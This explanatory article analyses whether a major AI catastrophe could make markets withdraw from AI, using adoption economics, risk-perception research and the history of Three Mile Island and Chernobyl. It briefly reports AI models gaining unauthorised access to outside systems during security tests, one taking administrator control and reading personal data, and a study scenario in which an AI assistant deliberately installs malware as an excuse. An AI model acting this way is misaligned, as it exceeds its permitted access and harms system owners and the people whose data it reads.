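# Market Withdrawal from AI after a Major Catastrophe, and When Sectors Abandon a Technology

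## What would it mean for a market to withdraw from AI?

Market withdrawal is a large, lasting fall in the purchase, supply, funding or insurance of a technology. Buyers and investors may choose to leave, or a government may force them to. In the extreme case, called abandonment, a sector stops using the technology and has no plan to resume. This happened to passenger airships, and to nuclear power in some countries, after disasters that made news around the world. During 2026, several well-known figures in artificial intelligence (AI) said that their field could be next. As of early December 2026, no AI accident has come near the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor disaster in Soviet Ukraine, so any answer has to rely on evidence from older technologies and smaller AI incidents.

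In February 2026, the month of his Michael Faraday Prize Lecture, the Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), Oxford University AI professor Michael Wooldridge warned that AI could have its own Hindenburg disaster. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* quotes him comparing AI with the German airship, which burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Wooldridge said the fire destroyed interest in airships worldwide, leaving "a dead technology from that point on", and called a similar moment "a real risk for AI". He argued that companies are selling a very promising technology with less testing than he would like, under commercial pressure he described as "unbearable". He said such a moment could come from a deadly software update for self-driving cars or a bad AI-driven decision that brings down a major company.

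Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, used Chernobyl as his comparison instead. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said in an interview that Landymore (2026) reported in November in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He meant an AI-powered attack on an energy system, causing a "massive brownout" that takes down power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, might mount the attack on their own or on someone's orders. Hinton added that "we could recover from it" and expected world leaders to start paying attention afterward, but he did not predict that anyone would stop buying AI.

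On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. In a passage quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), the company warned that even if its own models do no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Companies must disclose anything that might hurt shareholders, and Anthropic filled 93 pages with such risks, so the passage doesn't indicate how likely such an incident is. It does show that the company considers itself exposed to accidents it can't prevent. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away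 from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from the same month, describes the largest AI firms as "hostages of one another".

### Five outcomes under one name

People who warn of a Hindenburg or a Chernobyl for AI can mean different things. The outcomes below are ordered from the mildest withdrawal to the most complete.

| Outcome | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of one firm | That firm's sales and research | Its customers' use of AI, through rival suppliers |
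| Withdrawal of one product | Sale or use of a particular model or system | The maker's other products, and those of competitors |
| Exit of one sector | Use of AI in, say, hospitals or banks | Use everywhere else |
| Halt to new investment | New data centres and the training of new models | The installed base: the equipment and systems already in use |
| Abandonment of the whole technology | Purchase, use and development in every sector | Scattered private use at most |

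Wooldridge's comparison belongs in the last row, but his scenarios would not by themselves lead to the abandonment of AI. A deadly update would take one company's cars off the road, and perhaps every driverless car if regulators suspected the rest, but it would give a law firm no obvious reason to cancel its chatbot subscription. If an AI-driven decision ruined a large company, many people would blame the managers who let the software decide. Abandonment would also require outsiders to take one accident as evidence about AI in general.

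A market could withdraw from AI by halting new investment. A March 2025 essay in Just Security drew on the history of nuclear power to argue that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust, bring on restrictive regulation and stall innovation. The essay treats these as a single process, though the public can lose trust in a technology without any law being passed against it. Much of its nuclear evidence concerns the building of new reactors, and a country can stop ordering reactors while it runs its existing ones for decades. The AI equivalent would be that nobody pays to train the next generation of models while the present ones stay in use. Investment would fall enormously, but many users would hardly notice for the first year.

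AI executives disagree about what a Chernobyl-style disaster would do to their industry. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites reporting by *The Economist* in March 2026 that industry leaders fear an event that would taint the entire field. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an international association for safe AI, told NDTV that one chief executive had privately called a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". That executive was evidently picturing an industry that survives under stricter rules, which is not one of the five outcomes in the table.

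All of them also vary by duration and place. A moratorium, a temporary halt that a government orders or an industry adopts, may last weeks or decades, and it amounts to withdrawal only if purchases, funding or insurance stay low for years. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, according to the Just Security essay, the Japanese government halted all plans for new reactors, while Germany, far from the accident, gave up all 17 of its reactors. Withdrawal from AI could likewise vary by country. The main concern in the essay was that an accident would slow the United States and let China overtake it, which assumes that withdrawal in the United States would not spread to China.

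### Four routes out

*Customers* can leave fastest. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. Ortutay reports that a large part of its revenue comes from a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and a few distribution channels, so a single buyer's decision to leave would show in its accounts.

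*Capital* leaves when shareholders sell or lenders refuse to finance the next data centre. So far, warnings alone have not had that effect. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes investors who "piled in anyway" when Anthropic sold its shares in November.

*Insurance and liability* can lead firms to withdraw from AI by raising their costs. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, or courts make developers pay for harm their models cause, a firm may stop selling or using a product it would otherwise have kept. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's admission that after a catastrophic incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm.

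*Governments* can ban a use, suspend a product or stop buying it themselves, sometimes abruptly. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. This followed a dispute over permitted uses rather than an accident. Nolan explains that the company had refused to grant the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

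Trouble on one route can spread to another, and the structure of the AI business makes that fairly likely. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Anthropic warned that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computing. If an accident frightened away a tenth of its customers for a year, revenue would fall at once while the required payments stayed the same, so lenders would have reason to worry even if they thought the accident was a fluke. A temporary loss of customers could therefore cause a long shortage of capital.

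### A catastrophe or a bad investment

The same chain of defaults could start without any accident if AI earned less than its backers hoped. Disappointment, with no disaster involved, set off the "AI winters", the busts of the 1970s and 1980s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) contrasts those busts with the present boom, in which big technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on chips and data centres by late 2025.

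There were signs of disappointment in 2026 too. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described American companies as entering "sticker shock" over their AI bills. It also cited the consultancy Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Kennedy, writing after Anthropic's share sale, drew a comparison with the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, whose crash had nothing to do with safety.

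Commentators move easily between two kinds of collapse, one caused by disappointment with AI and the other by a catastrophe. Landymore's article on Wooldridge, for example, opens with the question of whether the AI bubble will burst, then turns to an airship fire. The two collapses differ in which users leave and what would bring them back. A disappointed customer keeps the uses of AI that are worth their cost and drops the others, some of which may return if the price falls. A hospital that has just learned that its diagnostic software harmed patients elsewhere may switch the software off even though it was saving money, and a discount will not persuade the hospital to switch it back on. The clearest sign of withdrawal after a catastrophe would therefore be a fall in use that begins soon after the event in places where AI was still worth its cost.

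An accident may happen when investors are already losing faith in AI. People would then blame the accident for some losses that were coming anyway, and share prices alone could not show how much of the fall it had caused.

### What counts as a catastrophe

From here on, a major AI-caused catastrophe is a sudden event that meets four conditions:

- **Cause.** The harm, or at least its scale, depended on what an AI system did or advised, or on an attacker's use of AI.
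- **Size.** Dozens of people or more die, or losses run to many billions of dollars, or millions of people go several days without power, water, payments or internet access.
- **Attribution.** The public learns of AI's part while the event is still news.
- **Survivability.** Markets, courts and governments still function afterwards.

The thresholds are rough, but most of the scenarios in circulation clearly meet them or clearly fall short. Hinton's brownout qualifies, as does Bhardwaj's scenario of mass misdiagnosis in a health system. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI executives privately preparing for a political backlash expect a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water, which would also qualify. Wooldridge's car update qualifies if it kills enough people, and Wooldridge's corporate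 collapse qualifies only if the losses spread well beyond the company.

The incidents of 2026 were serious but fell short of a major catastrophe, such as one that leaves a city without water. Mills recounts that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that in one case a model took administrator control and read an individual's personal information. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

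Misuse counts as well as malfunction because the public may not care much about the difference. Curi expects the "blame game" to begin whether a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's test environment or a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model already on sale. The difference could still matter to customers. If criminals use AI to black out a power grid, an accountant's AI software still works as well as it did before. A fatal fault in the software itself gives its users a more direct reason to stop using it.

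The attribution condition excludes some terrible events. Early in the American war on Iran in 2026, the US military destroyed an elementary school and killed more than 160 people. According to Tangermann, the Pentagon was reportedly using Claude to select targets in that war, and the military has refused to say whether it used AI to plan this strike. Without an answer, customers and insurers have only weak grounds for changing their minds about AI because of these deaths.

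Requiring a sudden event also leaves out the harm that worries Wooldridge most, which is chatbots flattering their users and feeding delusions. Landymore cites OpenAI's own figure of more than half a million people a week whose conversations with ChatGPT show signs of psychosis. This may well do more damage than a single crash, but it builds up gradually in private conversations. There is no equivalent of the film of a burning airship for the whole world to watch at once, so the harm would have to affect the market in some other way.

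The definition excludes the worst outcome people fear, a catastrophe that destroys humanity, because it would leave no buyers to lose confidence and no insurers to raise their prices. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

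### The view that AI is here to stay

Many people would reject the airship comparison because they think AI is already too useful and widespread to abandon. Curi's account of the companies' planning contains most of this argument. The world economy is already fragile and is now tied to the building of AI infrastructure, so slowing that work could hurt it. Anyone can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and no company or government can recall those copies. Most cybersecurity professionals think that only AI can defend against the harm such models might do. If they are right, a catastrophic cyberattack might lead customers to buy more AI.

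This argument is serious, but at most it rules out abandonment of the whole technology. Even if every part of it were true, new investment could halt or a few cautious sectors could stop using AI. Usefulness keeps customers only where they lack an acceptable substitute, and that will vary a good deal from a software company to a hospital ward. The spread of open-weight models limits what a ban could achieve, because nobody can recall them, but banks may still refuse to use them and insurers may refuse to cover them. The building boom gives politicians a reason to hesitate, but it also leaves the industry with huge fixed payments to meet if demand drops.

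The rest of the optimists' argument can be tested against history. It would be weaker if users just as attached to an earlier technology had left it after a single accident, or if AI's customers had already begun to leave after the smaller incidents of 2026.

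## How can one accident shrink a whole market?

After a disaster, each customer has to decide whether to go on using the technology. A simple rule describes the choice. The customer keeps the technology as long as

*V* − *C* − *pL* ≥ *S*

Here *V* is the technology's value to the user, *C* is its cost, *p* is the probability of an accident as the user sees it, and *L* is the loss the user would bear. *S* is the net value of the best substitute, which may be an older method or doing without. A distant accident usually leaves *V* and *C* roughly unchanged but changes what people believe about *p* and *L*.

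Suppose a tool is worth 100 a year to its user after costs. The user estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would lose them 10,000, so the expected loss is 10 a year and the tool is worth 90. Then a similar tool fails badly somewhere else, and the user now thinks an accident is twice as likely and would do three times the damage. The expected loss rises to 60, which reduces the tool's value to 40. A user with a substitute worth 70 would now switch, but one whose best alternative is worth 20 would keep the tool.

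Neither change alone would have driven anyone out. Doubling the probability would have left the tool worth 80, and tripling the loss would have left it worth exactly 70. The two changes in belief multiply, which is one reason a single event can empty a market when years of smaller worries did not. The user with the poor substitute would stay until the expected loss passed 80, eight times its original level.

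The rule counts only the user's own loss, and much of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, put a similar rule into an economic model of AI adoption. In the model, society should keep the new technology in a sector after a disaster only if its output, minus the damage it does, exceeds the old technology's output. A private firm makes the same comparison but counts only its own share of the damage. If that share is small, the firm may keep using the technology after a disaster even though it could easily switch back. In Hinton's brownout, most of the victims would never have bought the AI agents involved. Customers acting alone may therefore withdraw too little, unless courts or regulators make them pay for the harm.

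### Why young technologies are more exposed

An accident should move *p* further when people have only a short earlier record to go on. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

An accident raises people's estimate of a technology's risk more when they have less experience with it. Suppose people judge a new technology as if they had seen one accident in 10,000 system-years, where a system-year is one system running for one year. If an accident happens after 500 more system-years, their estimate rises to 2 in 10,500, nearly double. An older technology with 100 accidents in 1,000,000 system-years starts at the same rate, but one more accident over the next 500 raises its estimate by only about 1 percent.

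The same arithmetic makes recovery slow. The new technology would need another 9,500 system-years without an accident for its estimated risk to fall back to the original level. That would take 19 years with 500 systems in service. If half the users left, it would take 38, because the evidence that might bring customers back would accumulate half as fast.

An AI model's track record is hard to define. A popular model builds up a record very quickly, but its maker may replace it within months, and nobody knows how much of the old model's record should count for the new one. *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Zeckhauser, Kousky and Pratt, 2009) describes a general form of this problem, in which people often can't tell how many "trials" have taken place. For example, outsiders don't know how many terrorist attacks the authorities have prevented, so they can't work out a failure rate.

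They also doubt that most people revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. They conjecture that people overreact to a "virgin" risk, one they had neither experienced nor considered, and underreact to a familiar one. For example, if an unforeseen event should raise people's estimate of a probability from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, they might raise it to 5 percent instead.

House prices around St. Louis after the 1993 flood give the conjecture some support. Prices fell by about 3 percent on land that planners expected to flood about once in 500 years, whether or not the house had flooded. They hardly changed on land expected to flood once in 100 years, though many houses there did flood. Buyers there may already have been paying less, but Zeckhauser and colleagues think prices should still have moved because the flood was worse than any on record. This evidence covers only one flood in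 one county, so it doesn't settle the question.

For anyone who had followed the warnings, an AI catastrophe would be a "contemplated" risk, one that people recognise but have never experienced, rather than a virgin risk. The conjecture about virgin risks doesn't cover contemplated ones. Years of warnings could soften the shock. In one survey of law students after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about 40 percent said they had thought the risk of terrorism *higher* before the attacks than afterwards. They were probably misremembering. A manager who remembers always expecting an AI disaster may feel there is little to learn from one, and so change nothing.

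### When rivals suffer and when they gain

Users may also have a rival AI tool, worth 85 before the accident, to choose from besides the first tool and an older method worth 70. If they think the fault is peculiar to the first tool, the rival is still worth 85 and they switch to it. One firm fails, but the market for AI stays the same size. If they think the rival is just as dangerous, they subtract the same extra 50 for danger, which lowers its value to 35, and they return to the older method. Once users apply more than three tenths of the extra danger to the rival, its value falls below 70, and even a firm that has had no accident loses its customers.

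Customers are sometimes right to treat an accident in one product as evidence about all of them, because the products may share a part, a supplier or a design. Many AI products run on the same few underlying models, and competing developers train their models in similar ways. A bank that learns of a dangerous flaw in a common training method has good reason to worry about a supplier that has never had an incident. People in the nuclear industry say that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", as quoted by Verma and Williams (2025) in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*.

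But rivals can suffer without sharing the fault. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) reports that French makers of the cheese celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of maker. Shoppers had heard that the cheese was dangerous, and most couldn't check whether a particular French dairy was clean.

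*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993; journal version 1996) models how a group comes to share a reputation. A client can see only part of a supplier's past conduct, so it fills the gaps with what the group has done. The client would ignore the group if it had the supplier's complete record, and suppliers would gain nothing by behaving well if clients had no record at all. A wary client can also give the supplier a less sensitive task, where cheating would do less harm. Similarly, a hospital might let AI software write its appointment letters but stop it from reading scans.

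Tirole, writing mainly about corruption, showed how a single period of widespread cheating can permanently ruin a group's reputation. Suppose cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period, and many suppliers cheat. Their own reputations are now spoiled, so they have less reason to be honest afterward. Clients can't tell them from newcomers with clean records, and the suspicion lasts so long that the newcomers gain too little from being honest and cheat as well. This result depends on members leaving the group slowly enough that newcomers still face the old suspicion.

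Unlike corruption, an accident is not something anyone chooses, but AI developers do choose how much to spend on testing. A careful newcomer gains little from that spending if customers distrust the whole industry anyway. In Tirole's terms, the remedy is to make each firm's record easier to see. Inspectors could do that if customers believed their findings, and a catastrophe at one company would then do less damage to the others.

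There is some evidence that AI is especially prone to shared blame. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, gave 684 people a story about an office assistant called Ezal. Ezal either followed normal procedure or deliberately put malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Some participants read that Ezal was an AI and others that Ezal was human. The AI's misconduct lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, but the same misconduct by a human did not lower their opinion of humans in general.

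The comparison is a little uneven, since "humans in general" is a vast group that includes every participant. In an earlier experiment with 720 people, Manoli and colleagues asked about narrower groups, chatbot assistants and human personal assistants, and found no significant difference in how far the blame spread. However, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies of AI in government, with 3,724 participants, that people generalised the failures of an AI system more broadly than those of a human. The effect on people's opinions seems real, but it is unclear whether it would hold in a firm that depends on its AI tools, because nobody who read about Ezal had to give anything up.

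### Why reactions can go beyond the evidence

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly people will react to an accident. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained this in *Perception of risk* (1987) with the idea of a signal event, arguing that an accident's effects depend partly on what people take it to mean for the future. A train crash can kill many people without changing how anyone thinks about trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause far more alarm, because people conclude that the experts don't understand the system and that worse accidents will follow. At present, an AI accident would be much more like the laboratory accident than the train crash.

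A year later Slovic joined Kasperson and colleagues in describing how such a signal grows as it passes through society. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on some of the information and drop the rest. Heavy coverage can increase fear even when it is accurate. Public disagreement among experts adds to the fear, since listeners may conclude that nobody knows the facts. People then stop buying, sue or demand new laws in response to what they have heard. Those actions make further news and cause further harm. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter rules for the whole industry.

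The same process can also make people worry too little about a risk. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt all attracted less concern than their death tolls deserved. Harm from AI that builds up in private, such as the delusions that some chatbot users develop, could also get too little attention for years. Kasperson and colleagues called their account a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could ever predict which events would grow, so it is easier to apply after an accident than before one.

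Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how alarm spreads from one person to another. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a vivid accident, some people say publicly that the technology is dangerous. Others, who know little about it, reasonably take this as information and repeat it. Each repetition makes the danger come to mind more easily, so the belief spreads as part of what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade.

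The other part depends on reputation. Some people join in because disagreeing has become embarrassing. A hospital director may privately think the diagnostic software is safe but switch it off anyway, to avoid having to explain to a newspaper why it was still running. The director's estimate of *p* hasn't changed, but *L* has grown because it now includes the possible loss of the director's job.

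Activists, politicians and companies can start such cascades on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein thought that this sometimes did good by forcing attention onto a neglected problem. They also observed that people with a lot of private information may not be swayed. If so, withdrawal from AI would be uneven. A software company that can compare the headlines with years of its own results would probably be less likely to withdraw than a town council that has just bought its first AI system. Cascades can also stay local, so one profession might turn against AI while another keeps using it.

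A strong reaction to an accident can be reasonable, because the accident can reveal facts that the maker had hidden or never knew. Suppose customers think there is a 95 percent chance that a company tests its systems properly and a 5 percent chance that its testing is worthless. The chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year with proper testing and 1 in 100 with worthless testing. If a disaster happens within the year, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the testing is worthless at 84 percent. The estimated danger for the following year is then about 14 times what it was, even without panic or press coverage.

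The earlier calculation, in which the estimate only doubled, left out this kind of doubt about the people in charge. Such doubt is probably why evidence of concealment hurts an industry so much. Investigators can therefore undo part of the damage. If they show that the testing was sound and the cause was a rare fault that engineers can remove, much of the fourteenfold increase should go away. When customers leave in the first month, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is a cascade or a sensible response to bad news. How customers behave once the facts are known is better evidence of which it was.

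### Why investors may stop first

Investors can respond to doubt by waiting. Suppose a data centre would earn a profit of 50 if demand for AI holds up and lose 60 if it collapses. An investor who waits a year before deciding would learn which will happen, but would give up a fifth of the profit. If the investor believes demand has a 90 percent chance of holding up, building now has an expected profit of 39, compared with 36 for waiting. If an accident lowers that believed chance to 70 percent, the expected profit is 17 for building now and 28 for waiting, so the investor does better to wait.

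| | Expected profit from building now | Expected profit from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 39 | 36 |
| After the accident | 17 | 28 |

The uncertainty after an accident leads investors who would have built to wait, even when building at once would still be profitable on average. Economists call the advantage of keeping the decision open the option value of waiting. New investment can therefore stop while nearly everyone in the industry still expects it to be profitable. Owners of finished data centres have already spent the money, so it makes sense for them to keep running the machines as long as the machines earn more than they cost to run. A halt in construction is therefore the most likely early form of withdrawal, and it could last as long as the uncertainty does.

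Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to society as a whole, before any disaster has happened. In their model, a powerful new technology may have very harmful uses, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that it does. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to return to the old technology and will continue to suffer the damage. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least harm, and to extend it to others as confidence in its safety grows.

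One numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is of the harmful kind, and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. Damage would be between one and five times the sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because it can do more damage as it becomes more useful, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come.

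These are recommendations for an ideal planner, and private firms adopt faster because they ignore part of the damage. The model also applies after a disaster. A sector that can't return to its old method won't withdraw, whatever it now believes, so rapid adoption partly protects an industry from losing its customers while leaving the public less protected from harm. Where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, withdrawal is temporary. Users return to the old method while the new one improves, until the new one is worth using again despite the damage.

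The case for adopting AI slowly depends heavily on how people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms are discovered only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year and there is a 35 percent chance that it also does damage of 4. The first year has an expected loss of 0.4. But a full year of use shows whether the damage is real, and if it isn't, the benefit continues. With the second year's benefits discounted by a tenth, trying AI has an expected value of about 0.19 over the two years, so it is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first.

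That calculation works only if society actually stops when the bad news comes. Gans too finds reasons for caution when adoption is irreversible. The argument for adopting AI quickly therefore assumes that withdrawal is possible, which many of AI's supporters deny. A small-scale trial avoids some of this difficulty, because an algorithm that fails at that stage has few customers to lose. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators put uncertain systems through a restricted test and then decide whether to release or withdraw them.

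### Conditions for abandonment

Putting these mechanisms together suggests when an accident should lead people to abandon a technology altogether. Seven conditions would make it more likely:

- Users have a good substitute, as airship passengers soon did in the aeroplane.
- People believe, rightly or wrongly, that competing products share the fault.
- The technology's part in the disaster is clear, so that nobody can plausibly blame the weather or the operator.
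- The harm is of a kind that people dread, as they dread radiation, and the accident seems to promise more of it.
- Few people benefit from the technology, which leaves few voters or companies to defend it.
- The technology was barely worth its cost beforehand. American utilities, for example, were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island.
- Nobody can offer a credible fix. Airlines have often kept their passengers because investigators found the cause of a crash and manufacturers dealt with it.

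A substitute and a fault shared across the industry seem closest to being necessary. People tolerate a great deal of danger when they have no substitute, and they switch to a competitor if its product doesn't have the same fault. Clear attribution, dread and the lack of a fix determine the size and duration of the shock. The number of beneficiaries matters most when a government is considering a ban. Weak economics makes abandonment more likely, but also makes it harder to measure how much the accident contributed.

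## Did accidents stop nuclear power?

Nuclear power met most of these conditions. Coal and gas plants make the same electricity, people dread radiation, and the reactors' role in the three best-known accidents was obvious. Yet the world did not abandon the technology. It had 363 working reactors in 1985, the year before Chernobyl (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*), and 441 at the end of 2010 (Csereklyei, 2013, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*). But construction of new reactors nearly stopped across North America and western Europe. The accidents contributed to that, but their effect was smaller and less uniform than people who compare AI with nuclear power usually assume.

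### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a pump stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which had joined the grid only a year before. The control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown. A valve left closed after maintenance kept the emergency water out for eight minutes. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control panel didn't show that it was open, so the operators misread the problem and shut off more of the water. About half the core had melted by the time engineers found and closed the open valve.

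The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation. The average dose for the 2 million people around the plant was about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray (Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2020). The accident still frightened the country. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened two weeks earlier, and regulators issued an evacuation order based on a false reading and then withdrew it. American support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979.

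The market turned against nuclear power some years before the public did. American utilities made 40 percent of their reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). An earlier post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), notes that the last American order came in 1978 and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

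Slower growth in electricity demand caused much of nuclear power's decline. Until the early 1970s Americans used about 7 percent more electricity each year, a rate at which demand doubles in ten years, and utilities ordered reactors to match. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3 percent, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour, but they had 35 percent more by 1975, and the surplus stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to finish a reactor, even one it considers safe.

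The other problem was money. Interest rates peaked at about 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. At that rate an unpaid debt doubles in under four years, and a reactor earns nothing until it is complete. Builders had started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, and Csereklyei mentions projects that cost ten times their budgets. A 1978 law also opened power generation to independent companies, so investors rather than electricity customers began to carry the risk of overruns. One owner in Washington State spent $2.1 billion on a reactor, then shelved it indefinitely when it was 60 percent complete. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put that reactor on the cover of a report in the 1980s.

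Sources disagree about how many of the remaining 60 percent of cancellations the accident caused. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart*, which is pro-nuclear, blames the accident and the wave of new rules that followed it. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) uses the country's old goal of 1,000 reactors by the year 2000 as its starting point. It concludes that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and that replacing fossil fuels with the missing reactors could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident in March 1979, so a forecast based on the old goal counts an existing decline as an effect of the accident.

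Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules after Three Mile Island raised costs. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took the longest to build, possibly because so much of the work was finished by 1979 that changes meant redoing it. Koomey and Hultman also point out that costs rose and schedules slipped in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Three Mile Island probably both led to the cancellation of some half-built reactors that might otherwise have been completed and made a revival harder once interest rates came down, but it didn't start the decline.

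Existing plants fared much better. They carried on with the help of a federal cap on the industry's liability and a new inspection body that the utilities set up themselves. Even at Three Mile Island, the undamaged Unit 1 went back into service in 1985. According to Physics Today, it supplied more than 800,000 homes until it closed in 2019, fifteen years before its licence ran out.

### Chernobyl, 1986

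Chernobyl was a much worse accident, in a more dangerous type of reactor. On 26 April 1986 its staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a shutdown could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The power dropped to 30 megawatts, and the design was very unstable below 700. The operators continued the test, withdrawing nearly all the control rods, which raised the power to only 200 megawatts, and bypassing the automatic shutdown signals. When the cooling water boils in an RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, the chain reaction speeds up, whereas in most reactors it slows. The power surged, and explosions blew about eight tons of fuel out of the core, with no containment building to hold it in. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 about a defect in the control rods that probably made the surge worse, but nobody had corrected it.

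Two workers died at once at Chernobyl and another 28 people died soon afterwards, according to Oursler's *Is the World Finally Ready for Nuclear Energy?* Csereklyei cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 2,200 eventual radiation deaths among the clean-up workers. The authorities told local residents nothing for 36 hours, then moved some 115,000 people out in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 later.

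Only the Soviet Union and its allies used the RBMK reactor design, so a Belgian or Canadian utility learned little about its own reactors from the Chernobyl accident. The accident still hurt nuclear power's reputation in other countries, much as suspicion of one Swiss cheese extended to its French competitors. In Finland, the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent.

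Makarin and colleagues estimated the Chernobyl accident's effect on the industry by comparing the yearly growth in working reactors before and after April 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In the simplest version of the calculation, which allowed for lasting differences between countries, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. The fall was between 0.6 and 0.7 when they also allowed for national income or for each country's own trend. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it was between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year. In the other 19, it was about 0.3 in two versions of the calculation, and there was no fall in the simplest version.

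The paper multiplies 0.3 by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors, nearly as many as the world now has. This figure is somewhat doubtful. The same multiplication with the paper's larger estimates would give between 790 and 880. The sample also has no countries unaffected by Chernobyl to compare against, so the method attributes to the accident the effects of anything else that changed at about that time, such as the collapse in oil prices that began when Saudi Arabia raised its output in 1985.

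Counting working reactors is also misleading because reactors start running years after they are ordered. Makarin and colleagues observe that the American fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island and stopped growing after Chernobyl. This timing doesn't show that Chernobyl, rather than Three Mile Island, stopped the growth. American regulators had granted no construction permits since 1979, so the fleet was bound to stop growing when builders finished the last of the old orders, whatever happened in Ukraine.

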